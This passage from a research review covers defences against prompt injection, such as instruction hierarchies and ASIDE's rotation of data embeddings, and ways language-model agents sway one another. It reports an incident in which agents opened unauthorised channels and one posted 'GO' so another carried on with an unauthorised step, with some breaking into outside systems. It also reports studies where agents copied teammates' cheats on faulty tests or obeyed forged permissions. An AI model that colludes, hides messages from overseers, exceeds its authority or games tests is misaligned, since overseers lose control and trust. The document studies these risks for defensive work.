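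Another gap in some training data is the absence of conflicts between goals. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, distinguish goals, which specify what to accomplish, from constraints on how to do it. They found no examples of one goal competing with another in two existing training sets, from OpenAI and NVIDIA. A speaker creates this kind of conflict when it tries to get the listener to pursue the speaker's goal instead of the user's.

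They built 9,544 examples from pairs of text-processing instructions. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct response puts tags around the user's instruction without carrying it out. They divided a model's score on tasks with a conflicting instruction by its score on the same tasks without one. Training raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it, on benchmarks that did not resemble the training examples. They did not test speakers that adapt to the trained model, the case in which message filters for learned channels were least effective.

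### Marking text as data inside the model

A ranking still relies on the model to work out which text is an instruction. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction between instructions and data into the network. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token. Normally a token has the same embedding whether it occurs in an instruction or in data, such as a document. ASIDE rotates the embedding by 90 degrees if the token belongs to data. It splits the numbers into pairs and replaces each pair $(x_1, x_2)$ with $(-x_2, x_1)$. The model then learns to treat the two forms differently through ordinary fine-tuning, with no examples of attacks.

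In ASIDE, the software marks text as instruction or data according to where it came from, whereas the speaker in Chen's signalling game chose the marker. A sender whose text ASIDE treats as data therefore can't get it marked as an instruction, however it words the message.

A model gets a high separation score if it carries out unrelated instructions, called probes, when they are added to the instruction part of a task, but not when they are added to the data part. The test set has 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The comparison models in the table were given written markers and a prompt explaining which text was data. The last two columns show how often the models carried out the instructions in the test set, as a check on their usefulness.

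| Model | Separation, written markers | Separation, ASIDE | Instructions carried out, written markers | Instructions carried out, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Mistral 7B had the largest gain in separation, 44.1 points, but it also carried out far fewer instructions (25.3% instead of 45.0%). An earlier method, which adds a learned offset to the embeddings of data tokens instead of rotating them, brought no consistent improvement. To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues left the embeddings of the probes in the data part unrotated, and the model carried out those probes almost twice as often. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*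 (2025) extends the idea by adding the privilege signal to the network's intermediate layers.

These are small models in single exchanges, where it is clear in advance which text is data. In a team of agents, this is often unclear. When a planning agent assigns work to a coding agent, its messages are supposed to be instructions. Marking them as data would stop the coding agent from taking on the work, while marking them as instructions gives the planner back the control over the coding agent that marking was meant to remove.

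A listener that perfectly separates instructions from data, and treats every message as data, won't take orders from a speaker. But the speaker can still steer the listener by lying in a report if it knows what the listener will combine that report with.

### Teams trained by reinforcement learning

*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) is the clearest language-model counterpart of a speaker trained on the listener's actions. A small model writes advice for each request, a larger model reads the advice and answers, and the small model is rewarded according to the answer. The larger model never changes, and the method, like RIAL, needs no access to its weights. The advice can also guide models other than the one used in training, probably because they all read the same language. The speakers in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, by contrast, were trained with listeners very similar to their final target.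 The advisor was rewarded for success at the user's task, but the method would work the same way with a different reward.

When both models learn, influence can become lopsided. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examined ReMA, a system in which a "meta-thinking" agent directs the work and a reasoning agent carries it out. The paper measured an agent's causal influence by blocking attention to one of its steps and recording how much the later reasoning changed. After joint training, the reasoning agent had substantially less influence than the meta-thinking agent, and less than before training. Instructions that discouraged trivial replies raised performance by only 0.6 points. The reasoning agent's low influence could mean that it was following orders or that it was adding text no one needed, and the measurement can't distinguish between the two.

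Joint training can also improve a team's performance. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), training a main agent together with its sub-agents gave better results than training the main agent alone. The agents shared a goal, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of their messages from the effect of better work by the sub-agents.

Players have conflicting interests in social deduction games, where some hide their roles. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models for such games in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) uses one reward for working out hidden facts from the conversation and another for "social influence", meaning that a player's words change what others later believe or decide. The second is close to the influence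 reward that Jaques and colleagues used. Their argument that influential messages must be useful is much weaker here, because a player with a hidden role benefits when others believe something false.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an unplanned case in which agents in internal security evaluations found a way to exchange messages, although they were supposed to work separately. Some went on to break into outside systems. One agent had paused because it noted in its written reasoning that the next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, remarking that "GO authorization arrived". The message contained no evidence that anyone had permitted the step. The listener took a command as a report that permission had been given, so Lewis's ambiguity also occurs in plain English.

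Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part. The evidence comes from an investigation after the fact rather than an experiment, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training that allowed agents to collaborate. It is now building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

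### Obeying a message and copying an example

An agent can also change what another does without telling it anything. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' submitted code. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too.

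Vaid then varied single items in what the agents read. The last column of the table shows the measure of causal influence for these results, assuming the agent is equally likely to see either version. These figures are lower bounds because they pool different problems.

| Item added | Agents that cheated without it | Agents that cheated with it | Influence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat (GPT-4.1) | 9% | 86% | 0.49 |
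| A chat message in which the cheater endorses the cheat | 64% | 63% | 0.00 |
| A chat message in which an honest agent warns against it | 64% | 21% | 0.14 |
| A line stating that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% | 0.11 |

The example had a large effect, and the cheater's recommendation added nothing to it, so agents were influenced without a command. Part of the effect came from the example making cheating seem permitted. When agents working alone saw no example but read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read that sentence. Part of the effect probably came from seeing a method that worked, because 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw. None of the 17 experiments had a teammate order the cheat without showing one, so they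 don't show how well a command alone would have worked.

*The Troy Moment* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. It gave agents impossible tasks and showed them either a peer that had broken a restriction or a forged permission to break it. OpenAI's model Sol made no forbidden edits after seeing the peer, and its reasoning generally treated the example as irrelevant. The forged permission did change Sol's behaviour, by setting a claimed authority against the standing rule. Another model, Anthropic's Fable, had only six or seven runs in the reported conditions, so small differences mean little. Models also differ a great deal. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

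The distinction matters to a designer because an instruction hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, and an example isn't an instruction. Vaid's agents broke a rule that no other instruction contradicted. A speaker that can't give orders could still plant an example for the listener to copy.

### What carries over from small channels

Two results carry over well to language models. A speaker can learn to steer a listener whose weights never change, as the advisor models show. False reports also work, as in the map experiment.

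A second source of information also helps language models, but only in some cases. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, 61 of 80 agents copied it when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. When the record did mark the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Vaid's warnings were always honest. A dishonest speaker could use the same channel to warn teammates off correct work, and it's unclear whether they would notice.

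Other results seem to be untested with language models. No one appears to have checked whether joint training turns language models' reports into commands. Testing this would require holding a message fixed while changing what the listener itself knows. The pressure from narrow channels should be weaker, since a sentence has room for both the target and the next move. There also seems to be no version of *Adversarial Cheap Talk* in which a speaker uses messages alone to shape how a language model learns.

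It is also unclear how long a trained ranking of instructions would last in a team that keeps learning. If following a teammate's text earns reward, further training will favour following it, whatever its initial rank. Blumenkamp and Prorok's cooperative agents learned to rely on their teammates in much the same way.
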